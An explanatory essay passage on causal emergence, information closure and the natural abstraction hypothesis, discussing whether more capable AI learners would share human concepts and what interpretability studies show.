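For some large-scale questions, even unlimited memory and computing power give a learner almost no advantage. In the chain with K = 1, a magnet's direction gives only 0.0001 bits of information about the direction of the magnet 16 places to its right. Knowing the directions of a million more magnets to the left of the first magnet adds nothing, because they are connected to the distant magnet only through the one you already know. But to know the direction of one of those million magnets, you have to look at it or at magnets close to it.

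Near a critical point, information travels much further. At the critical temperature of a two-dimensional sheet, the correlation between magnets falls with the fourth root of distance, so it becomes ten times weaker only when they are 10,000 times as far apart. Small differences in temperature also matter more at larger scales. Each time the blocks double in width, the effective distance from the critical temperature roughly doubles. After ten doublings, a difference of 0.1% grows to about 100%, enough to determine whether blocks about 1,000 magnets wide tend to have a clear overall direction. A learner would need to measure the temperature very precisely to predict this, but could still ignore most other microscopic details.

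These results concern probabilities. Individual events can be much more sensitive to small details, as in the turbulence simulations described earlier.

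## Can a coarse description carry information that the fine one lacks?

In the examples so far, the best coarse descriptions kept everything that mattered for some question and dropped the rest. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi went further. They argued that a system's causal relationships can be stronger at a coarse level than at a fine one, even though the fine level completely determines the coarse one. They call this causal emergence. If coarse descriptions really contained extra information, even a learner with unlimited capacity would need them.

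### Setting every state equally often

Their measure, effective information, works like a randomised experiment. An experimenter sets a system to each of its n possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the mutual information between the state set and the state that follows. Hoel illustrates it with a light switch in *a primer on causal emergence*. If the bulb is always on when the switch is up and off when it is down, the effective information is 1 bit. If the bulb fails to light one time in five when the switch is up, it is 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 positions, each giving a different brightness, has 8 bits.

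Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, splits the measure into two factors:

effective information = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 if every state has one certain successor, and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is above zero when some next states are more common than others overall, for example because many states lead to the same one. Merging states always reduces log₂ n, so a coarse description can score higher only if the other factor grows enough to outweigh this.

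Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system jumps at random to one of those seven. The eighth state never changes. In the fine description, all eight next states are equally common, so their entropy is 3 bits. After seven of the eight settings, the experimenter can't tell which of seven states will follow, so the uncertainty is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The effective information is therefore 3 − (7/8 × 2.81), or about 0.54 bits.

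If we merge the first seven states into a single state A and call the eighth B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so the coarse description scores 1 bit. With 1,000 states instead of eight, the fine description would score 0.011 bits, and the coarse one would still score 1 bit.

Randomness isn't essential. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses a deterministic version in which the first seven states all lead to state 1. The fine description again scores 0.54 bits, because seven of the settings have the same effect.

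### Where the extra half bit comes from

The two scores come from different experiments. The fine experiment sets the eighth state one time in eight, and the coarse experiment sets it half the time. You can also run each experiment at the other level:

| How often the experimenter sets the eighth state | Fine description (bits) | Coarse description (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 | 0.54 |
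| Half the time, with the other seven states sharing the rest equally | 1 | 1 |

The two descriptions in each row are equally informative. Causal emergence appears only when you compare the fine description in the first row with the coarse one in the second. Aaronson calls the effect a normalization issue. Someone who knows the exact state can always work out the coarse one, so they can predict the future at least as well as someone who knows only the coarse state.

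The same is true of every system. Setting a coarse state means putting the system into one of the fine states that belong to it, and the coarse result can be calculated from the fine result. Calculation can't create information (a theorem called the data processing inequality). The coarse description therefore can't provide more bits than the fine one in the same experiment, and no experiment can provide more bits than the fine system's channel capacity, which is 1 bit in this example. Hoel accepts this limit.

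He argues that a coarse description resembles an error-correcting code. Suppose a channel has four symbols. Each of the first three comes out as a random one of those three, while the fourth arrives intact. A sender who gives each symbol its own meaning attempts 2 bits per step, but only 0.81 get through. A sender who treats the first three as "0" and the fourth as "1" sends 1 bit per step without errors. A 12-bit message takes twelve steps instead of six, but it arrives correctly.

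The comparison with codes supports Aaronson's side at least as well. The fine description already shows that the first three symbols behave identically, so a sender who has it can find the reliable code. That code makes better use of the channel but doesn't change its capacity.

### Which experiment is fair?

Hoel replies in *a primer on causal emergence* that using the same experiment at both levels would make the strength of a cause depend on irrelevant details, such as how many arrangements of atoms count as each position of a switch. Suppose that three times as many arrangements count as "up" as count as "down". Setting each arrangement equally often would put the switch up 75% of the time, and a perfectly reliable switch would score 0.81 bits instead of 1.

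This is a good reason to test switches with equal numbers of ups and downs, but not to think that the atomic description leaves something out, because someone who had it could simulate the same test and get the same 1 bit. Hoel also acknowledges that nobody has proved that effective information is the only correct measure of causation, and considers this a stronger criticism than Aaronson's.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that setting a coarse state can be ambiguous. Total cholesterol, for example, includes one type associated with more heart disease and another associated with less, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type you raise. Hoel's method averages evenly over the fine states in a group, but a real drug or diet might not. One of the paper's referees defended Hoel, arguing that merging states with opposite effects should lower the score, so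 the method would tend not to merge them. Xia and Bareinboim, in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, say that most other theories of causal abstraction assume such ambiguity doesn't arise, and they propose a version that allows it.

Eberhardt and Lee also show that coarse-graining a system and then running it for several steps can give a different answer from running it first and coarse-graining afterwards. For example, suppose a system always goes from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3, where it stays. If you merge states 1 and 2 and average over them, the merged state has a 50% chance of lasting another step, and so a 25% chance of lasting two. But the system is actually always in state 3 after two steps. Effective information penalises this particular grouping, but the original theory had no rule against such groupings.

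In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) questions whether the theory is about causes. Setting a coarse state also sets a fine state, so no additional causal process takes place at the coarse level. Dewhurst concludes that a better explanation emerges at the coarse level, and suggests that Hoel has found a way to measure how useful Dennett's real patterns are. In principle, someone who could track every fine state could make the same predictions and interventions without using those patterns.

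### A new score for the same idea

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory to measure how sufficient and how necessary each cause is for its effect. One way to calculate the score is determinism minus degeneracy, which equals effective information divided by log₂ n. The table compares this score with effective information for several eight-state systems, each with a two-state coarse description.

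| System | Effective information, fine (bits) | Effective information, coarse (bits) | New score, fine | New score, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states that jump at random among themselves, one that stays put | 0.54 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Two groups of four, with random jumps within each group | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Eight states that all stay put | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both descriptions of the second system provide 1 bit, so the system shows no emergence under the original theory. It does under the new one, because the fine description distinguishes eight states to provide that bit, while the coarse one distinguishes only two.

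Hoel points out that the new score doesn't depend on using different experiments at different levels. In the first system, if the experimenter sets the eighth state half the time in both descriptions, each description provides 1 bit. The fine description scores 1/3, because its eight states could carry 3 bits, and the coarse one scores 1. This answers Aaronson's objection, but only by changing what the score measures. It is now the share of a description's distinctions that make a difference, so a coarse description can score higher without providing more information.

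Hoel wouldn't accept that this makes the coarse level merely a convenient compression. He argues that the coarse level reduces uncertainty about causes. None of the first seven states guarantees a particular successor, whereas A, the coarse state that groups them, is always followed by A. But the fine description also implies that each of those seven states leads to one of the seven, even though it has no name for the group.

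The revision also discards inconsistent groupings, such as the merger of states 1 and 2 above. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), other researchers have added a requirement that coarse states predict fine ones to a given accuracy.

Hoel also no longer looks for a single best level. He merges states step by step and records how much the score improves each time. If the improvements are spread evenly over many steps, the system has high "emergent complexity". In Hoel's comparison, a system with two groups of interchangeable states scores 1.67 bits, and a similar one with some structure inside the groups scores 2.07 bits. These figures depend on the order in which he merges states, and even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Jansma and Hoel argue in *Engineering Emergence* (2025) that many systems, including simple ones, have several levels that contribute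 to their causal workings, but that these are a small subset of the possible levels.

### Information that only the whole provides

Many staircases have a light controlled by a switch at each end. You can tell whether the light is on if you know the positions of both switches, but not if you know only one. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) bases a different theory of emergence on this kind of information. In its simplest version, a feature of a system is emergent if it provides information about the future that no single part provides.

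In one example from Rosas and colleagues, the parity of a row of bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) tends to persist. Suppose it stays the same 90% of the time and the bits are otherwise random. Knowing the parity then gives you 0.53 bits of information about the next parity. Knowing only 99 of 100 bits tells you nothing about it, because the last bit could make the parity odd or even. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, since the parity affects only itself. In another example, the parity determines the next value of one particular bit, which they call downward causation.

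The theory is consistent with the data processing inequality because Rosas and colleagues consider only features that add no predictive power once you know the complete state. They compare a feature's predictive power with that of the parts taken separately, so a learner that can consider all the parts together isn't missing any information.

As Rosas and colleagues acknowledge, emergence in their sense always depends on how you divide the system into parts. For example, you could describe two bits by giving the first bit and whether the two match. The second part is then the parity, so a single part provides the information that previously required both.

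The method of Rosas and colleagues has the practical advantage that it can test whether a system has any emergent feature without first identifying the feature. *Emergence* (2025) explains that Hoel's original method requires either a grouping chosen in advance or a search for the grouping with the most effective information. Hoel objects that the measure used by Rosas and colleagues depends on what the system happens to do. If a component copies its own value perfectly but has always been 0, its past and future share no information, even though each value causes the next.

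### Levels that run like software

When a computer adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on what each electron in the chip is doing. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) look for natural systems with levels that are similarly independent of the details below them. They call a coarse level informationally closed if its own history predicts its future as well as the full fine history does. They prove this is equivalent to causal closure, which means that every fine distinction that affects the coarse level's future is already visible at that level. Israeli and Goldenfeld required much the same of their coarse rules for cellular automata.

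A simple model of a gas meets this condition. It has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, not on which molecules are in the left chamber. With 40 molecules there are about 1.1 trillion possible arrangements but only 41 counts, and a simulation that tracks only the count gives exactly the right probabilities for later counts.

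Rosas and colleagues find the same property in a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which the connections between neurons store several patterns. The probability of each neuron's next state depends only on how closely the network's current activity matches each stored pattern. If 1,000 neurons store five patterns, five numbers are enough to predict how retrieval will proceed.

Their magnet example is more limited. They show that a system's total energy can be closed, but assume that swapping any two magnets leaves the energy unchanged. That isn't true of the sheets of magnets in the previous section, where each magnet interacts mainly with its neighbours.

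As with the cellular automata, a valid summary can be trivial. For example, a description that records only pure noise is closed. Rosas and colleagues screen out such cases by working out the simplest machine that could produce each level's behaviour. For pure noise, that machine has a single state. Hoel makes the related criticism that closure shows that a coarse description is valid, but not that it contributes anything.

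A system can also have a huge number of closed levels. In the model gas, you could choose any 20 of the 40 molecules and track how many of those are in the left chamber. Knowing the full arrangement wouldn't help you predict that count's future any better than knowing the count itself, and the same is true of the position of any one molecule. Subsets of any size work, so there are more than a trillion such descriptions. Closure therefore can't explain why people count all the molecules. A better explanation is that they are interested in something like pressure, which depends on the total.

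### Reasons to use the coarse level anyway

There might be no causal emergence, even by Hoel's measures, for a learner that knew the exact state of a closed physical system. In classical mechanics, each exact state has one successor and one predecessor, like the last system in the table above, so the fine description already gets the highest possible score. Hoel agrees that emergence would disappear then, but replies that only a model of the entire universe could be closed, and that nobody could intervene from outside it. In a model of anything smaller, outside influences look like noise.

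An unlimited learner would still have to decide what counts as a good explanation. Hoel gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact positions and speeds of the particles in the room predict the reading, but countless other arrangements would have produced the same one. If you want to know what would have had to be different for the reading to change, the useful answer is the temperature. The learner could find this out from the particles by testing which changes would alter the reading, and it would then have worked out the temperature, even if it had no word for it.

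Coarse levels can also be easier to control. Rosas and colleagues point out that changing the momentum of one molecule in a glass of water is almost impossible, while warming the whole glass is easy. In the model gas, a learner that sets the number of molecules in each chamber has as much control over later numbers as one that places every molecule individually. The second learner can do other things, though, such as put a chosen molecule in a chosen chamber.

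A coarse description can require much less computation. Rosas and colleagues describe simulations of refugees moving between locations, used to predict how many people will be at each camp. Simulating each person takes computation in proportion to the number of people. Under certain conditions, a simulation that tracks only the number at each location gives the same probabilities, and the computation it needs depends mainly on the number of locations. With 100,000 people and 20 locations, it updates 20 numbers instead of 100,000. A learner with unlimited computation could simulate everyone and add up the totals afterwards. The detailed simulation would also show where a particular family had gone, which the totals can't.

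## Would a far more capable learner share human categories?

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis implies that a far more capable learner would share many human categories. In a reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth argues that a learner can always reason correctly at a lower level, such as that of atoms, but this may take exponentially more computation or data. It can also reason efficiently with summaries that don't fit the world, but then it will make mistakes. He thinks that reasoning both efficiently and correctly requires natural abstractions, so nearly all highly capable learners will use them.

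The amount of computation needed to simulate atoms isn't enough to establish that a far more capable learner would share human categories. Describing an apple as 200 million tiny cubes is feasible and far more detailed than any word, and Carlsson and colleagues found many efficient ways to name colours that no surveyed language uses. Wentworth therefore needs a further claim, that each environment offers a discrete set of natural abstractions and not a continuous range of equally good ones. In his account, weaker learners use part of the set, while a fully general learner has to be able to use almost all of it.

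Another commenter on the post suggests that colour words may be compatible with the hypothesis, although they look like a counterexample. Distance isn't a convention, even though different cultures have measured it in metres, yards or cubits. Similarly, hue and lightness could be natural abstractions even if the boundary between green and blue isn't. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend but narrower, because many everyday words depend on where people draw such boundaries.

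### Summaries that any part reveals

Wentworth and David Lorell give the idea a precise form in *Natural Latents*. A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. It is natural for a set of observations if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the latent, the observations tell you nothing more about one another.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from any one of the observations.

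The topic (animals or tools) in Kirchner's example of words and files meets both conditions. Any one word reveals the topic, and once you know the topic is tools, seeing "hammer" first doesn't help you guess whether the next word will be "saw". The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature, and once you know the temperature, the details of distant chunks are nearly independent.

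Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, and that each uses a latent that mediates between the observations. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he uses. Any variable that makes the observations independent must determine whatever they have in common, which includes Alice's latent.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either entire observation as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either observation alone.

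If Bob uses the first word as his latent, his concepts are "cat", "dog", "hammer" and "saw", and he may have no concept of an animal or a tool. The theorem guarantees that someone could work out the topic from his concepts, but not that he ever will. The two latents have to match only if Bob's is natural as well.

Natural latents don't always exist, and the interesting ones are usually approximate. In one example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If all biases are equally likely, you can nearly always tell from the second batch which side came up more often in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority result.

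The category "apple" fits the conditions less well. Suppose that half of all apples are red and half are green, and that the two sides of an apple always match. If you know only that something is an apple, seeing one side still gives you one bit of information about the other. "Apple" therefore doesn't mediate between the two sides, but "red apple" and "green apple" might. The conditions can favour finer categories than the ones people use by default.

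Wentworth (2020) considers a different use of such words in *Alignment By Default*. He describes "tree" as a summary of everything about one tree that is relevant to distant trees. The general properties of apples would be a natural latent of this kind, because any large sample of apples would reveal them. But a learner could summarise each variety of apple in the same way, so this doesn't single out the level of "apple" either.

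### What the gas example supports

In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) uses the example of a gas to argue that some abstractions come from the world and not from the observer. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. Even a superintelligence would start with some uncertainty, so after a short time its best predictions, like those of a human or an alien, would depend only on the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

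This is a strong example because chaos limits what a learner can know as well as what it can calculate. But the best summary still depends on the timescale. Sound takes about a millisecond to travel 30 centimetres, so a learner predicting the pressure half a millisecond ahead has to track sound waves. To predict the pressure years ahead, it might have to allow for leaks, which would change the number of molecules.

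Physicists also make choices when they coarse-grain a gas. To calculate its entropy in classical physics, they divide the possible positions and speeds of the molecules into cells, but the theory doesn't fix the size of the cells. The choice of size does little harm to Wentworth's argument, because resizing all the cells equally only adds a constant to the entropy and doesn't affect the conservation of energy. The choice of variables matters more. An observer who can tell two isotopes apart may need to record how they are mixed, while one who can't will treat the mixture as a single gas.

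There is no comparable argument for most everyday concepts. *The Plan* also acknowledges that natural latents indicate what information a learner has to pass around, but reveal much less about how to represent that information or what laws connect one high-level variable to another.

### Different senses and different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners converge on the same concepts because they resemble each other. A learner with a black-and-white camera, for example, won't form the concept "blue". Wentworth replies that different senses make convergence harder, but not impossible. People can't see radio waves or ultraviolet light, but they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew.

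The post's main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square under it. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, it could store 72 separate instructions, one for each square and colour. If its program has to be short, it can group the squares into "top half" and "bottom half" and use only four instructions. Another player scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle, so "rim" and "middle" are more useful categories for it.

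This shows that two learners with the same senses and limits can form different categories because their goals differ. But the squares in the game start out in random colours, so the grid has no patterns for a learner to discover. Wentworth's hypothesis is about worlds with patterns and learners whose goals require general abilities.

In this game, a player with more goals needs finer distinctions rather than a single set of coarse categories. A player that had to play both versions well would need to distinguish four regions, one of which is the top part of the rim. If each new goal divided the squares into two groups at random, ten goals would usually be enough to distinguish nearly all 36 squares. A player with many goals would do better to remember each square's row and column and work out groupings as needed.

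A commenter on the post points out that if both players used the same board, each would have a reason to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. A learner that lives among people likewise has a reason to learn human categories, however strange its own goals are.

### Agreement that breaks under pressure

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately but both needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which don't have one, look very different. Similarly, learners under similar pressures may arrive at the same concept even if it isn't the only good one.

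An ordinary image classifier and a person can agree about natural photographs of apples and still have different concepts of an apple. Someone can alter an apple photograph in a way that a person barely notices but that makes the classifier confidently label it a toaster.

The post describes an experiment in which Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to agree. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the alterations that did fool them made sense to people. For instance, to turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and reused the cloud's white areas as snow. The human-like concepts therefore depended on the classifiers' design as well as on the images.

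Wentworth could reply that ordinary classifiers aren't capable enough to have found the natural abstraction. If he is right, highly capable learners with different designs should agree even on images altered to fool one of them. If concepts are merely convergent, this agreement may fail whenever the design or the training changes. A commenter on the post objects that nearly all learners face the most important pressures, which are to predict well and to use resources efficiently. Those shared pressures are a good reason to expect some convergence, but the classifiers that mistook apples for toasters were also under pressure to predict well.

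### Concepts that depend on the learner

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has described the thinking of AI systems as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, quotes this and gives perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AI concepts would be alien to humans.

Yudkowsky's reply to the post is more moderate. He wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts related to actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on the learner's own workings. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand", since an AI with nothing like human effort might instead classify problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He thinks human values also depend heavily on how human minds work.

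The theories of limited resources support him on this point. What is easy for a learner depends on which of its resources are scarce, so a learner with different limits would find different things easy.

However, an AI that predicts human behaviour has to know what people find easy, which is one more fact about its environment. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth estimated a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. Such a system might use that representation only to predict people, much as biologists understand honeybee dances without using them to find food.

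### Do models become clearer and then stranger?

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes how models become easier or harder to understand as they grow more capable. He attributes the view to Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, but stresses that the account is his own interpretation. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer until about human level, after which the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

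Some evidence supports the rising part of the curve. Small networks store several features in the same direction of their internal activity, while larger ones gradually give each feature its own, according to *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should release small versions of their models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), four measures of interpretability improved as computation increased about a thousandfold. But the designers had built those models to use concepts people can understand, so the result shows that models designed this way can stay interpretable as they grow, but not that other models would.

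Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people understood features extracted from six vision models. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. Other participants described features in words.

| Model | Training material | Score for locating features (chance = 50) | Average confidence of descriptions (out of 5) |
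|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 3.38 |

The four newer models scored lower than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. Alternatively, the older models may have scored higher because their labels taught them human categories. People were also most confident about DINOv2, whose features they were worst at locating, so confidence may not show that people understand a feature.

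Colin and colleagues tested too few models to settle whether interpretability is related to performance, though they conclude that it isn't. With six models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant. All six correlations between their measures of interpretability and scores for classifying images or dividing them into regions were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so interpretability could still decline as performance improves. Models whose similarity judgments matched people's broad categories were easier to understand (correlation about 0.84), while agreement on fine distinctions made no clear difference.

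The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, discussed in *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), holds that increasingly capable models approach a shared representation of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found much weaker evidence of overall convergence after correcting for model size, although models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours. Agreement could also come from the training data alone, since most models learn from photographs and text that people made.

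Models can share a representation and still use it differently. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) cites a study by Usama and Chang in which the similarity between models' internal activity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.875 just before they committed to an answer to 0.274 afterwards. Comparisons with human brains are also hard to interpret. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that larger models predict brain activity better, but that this advantage shrinks or reverses after controlling for the fact that larger models' activity has more dimensions.

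None of these studies tests the last part of the curve, where concepts become alien above human level. A recent mathematical proof offers a hint. Work on one problem had followed an approach from a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős until GPT-5.4 Pro found a proof using a different approach. The proof relies on the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying prime numbers, so people could follow it even though they had overlooked that approach. But a written proof doesn't show which concepts the model used to find it.

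### What Dennett's Martians would miss

Dennett's Martians predict human behaviour from physics alone, without any coarse concepts of people. In *The intentional stance*, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials. They would miss the fact that countless other movements could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. The coarse description "He wants to buy 500 shares" covers all those cases.

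*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* presents the objection that if the Martians don't need the concept of belief to predict what a person will do, then whether that person has beliefs seems to depend on who is making the predictions. In *True Believers*, Dennett responds by imagining a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman learns by phone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, and can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

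A defender of the Martians can answer that a perfect predictor loses nothing it needs, because anything the Martians could predict from the broker's aims they could also predict from the physics. As with the thermostat, they could test which details mattered. If each of 20 details of the call could take two forms, there would be about a million versions to simulate, which beings with unlimited computation could easily do.

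This answer is right about prediction. The pattern is objective, because the simulations would show that it exists, but the Martians never need to look for it. A learner with limited computing power, however, can avoid nearly all of that computation by describing the broker's aim. Dennett also argues that the Martians would have to think of themselves as having beliefs, because they observe, predict and communicate.

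*Alignment By Default* makes a related distinction between predicting the world and having goals about things in it. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about the trees and can make predictions without picking them out, but someone who wanted to use it to protect the trees would need a way to do so. Wentworth adds that such a model can do without abstractions only because it passes around huge amounts of information, which he doesn't expect real systems to be able to do any time soon.

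### Adding finer concepts or replacing coarse ones

Like the bird experts, a more capable learner could add finer concepts and keep the coarse ones. Suppose it distinguishes 1,000 kinds of fruit, including many kinds of apple. To have the concept "apple" as well, it only needs to record which of the 1,000 kinds are apples, which takes at most 1,000 bits. That is very little storage, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groupings, and the fine categories alone don't show which one people use. The learner needs some reason to pick out the human grouping, such as talking to people or predicting what they will buy.

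A far more capable learner can recover the human concept exactly only if its own categories fit inside ours. If it put some red apples in the same category as some tomatoes and kept no other information about them, it couldn't tell which were apples. The theorem about natural latents guarantees that Bob's concepts, "cat", "dog", "hammer" and "saw", fit inside "animal" and "tool". There is no such guarantee for concepts that aren't natural latents, and the learner might need to store a second set of categories alongside its own.

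Pierucci and colleagues consider a model that has human concepts and also uses distinctions that people have no adequate concept for. They argue that researchers could find such a distinction, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to say what it means. They also prove that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions, but the proof doesn't show that any trained model uses the indescribable ones.

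Researchers usually search a model for concepts they can already name, such as truth or sentiment, so they are more likely to find its human-like concepts than its other ones. A model could pass every test for the concept "apple" while basing its decisions on something else.
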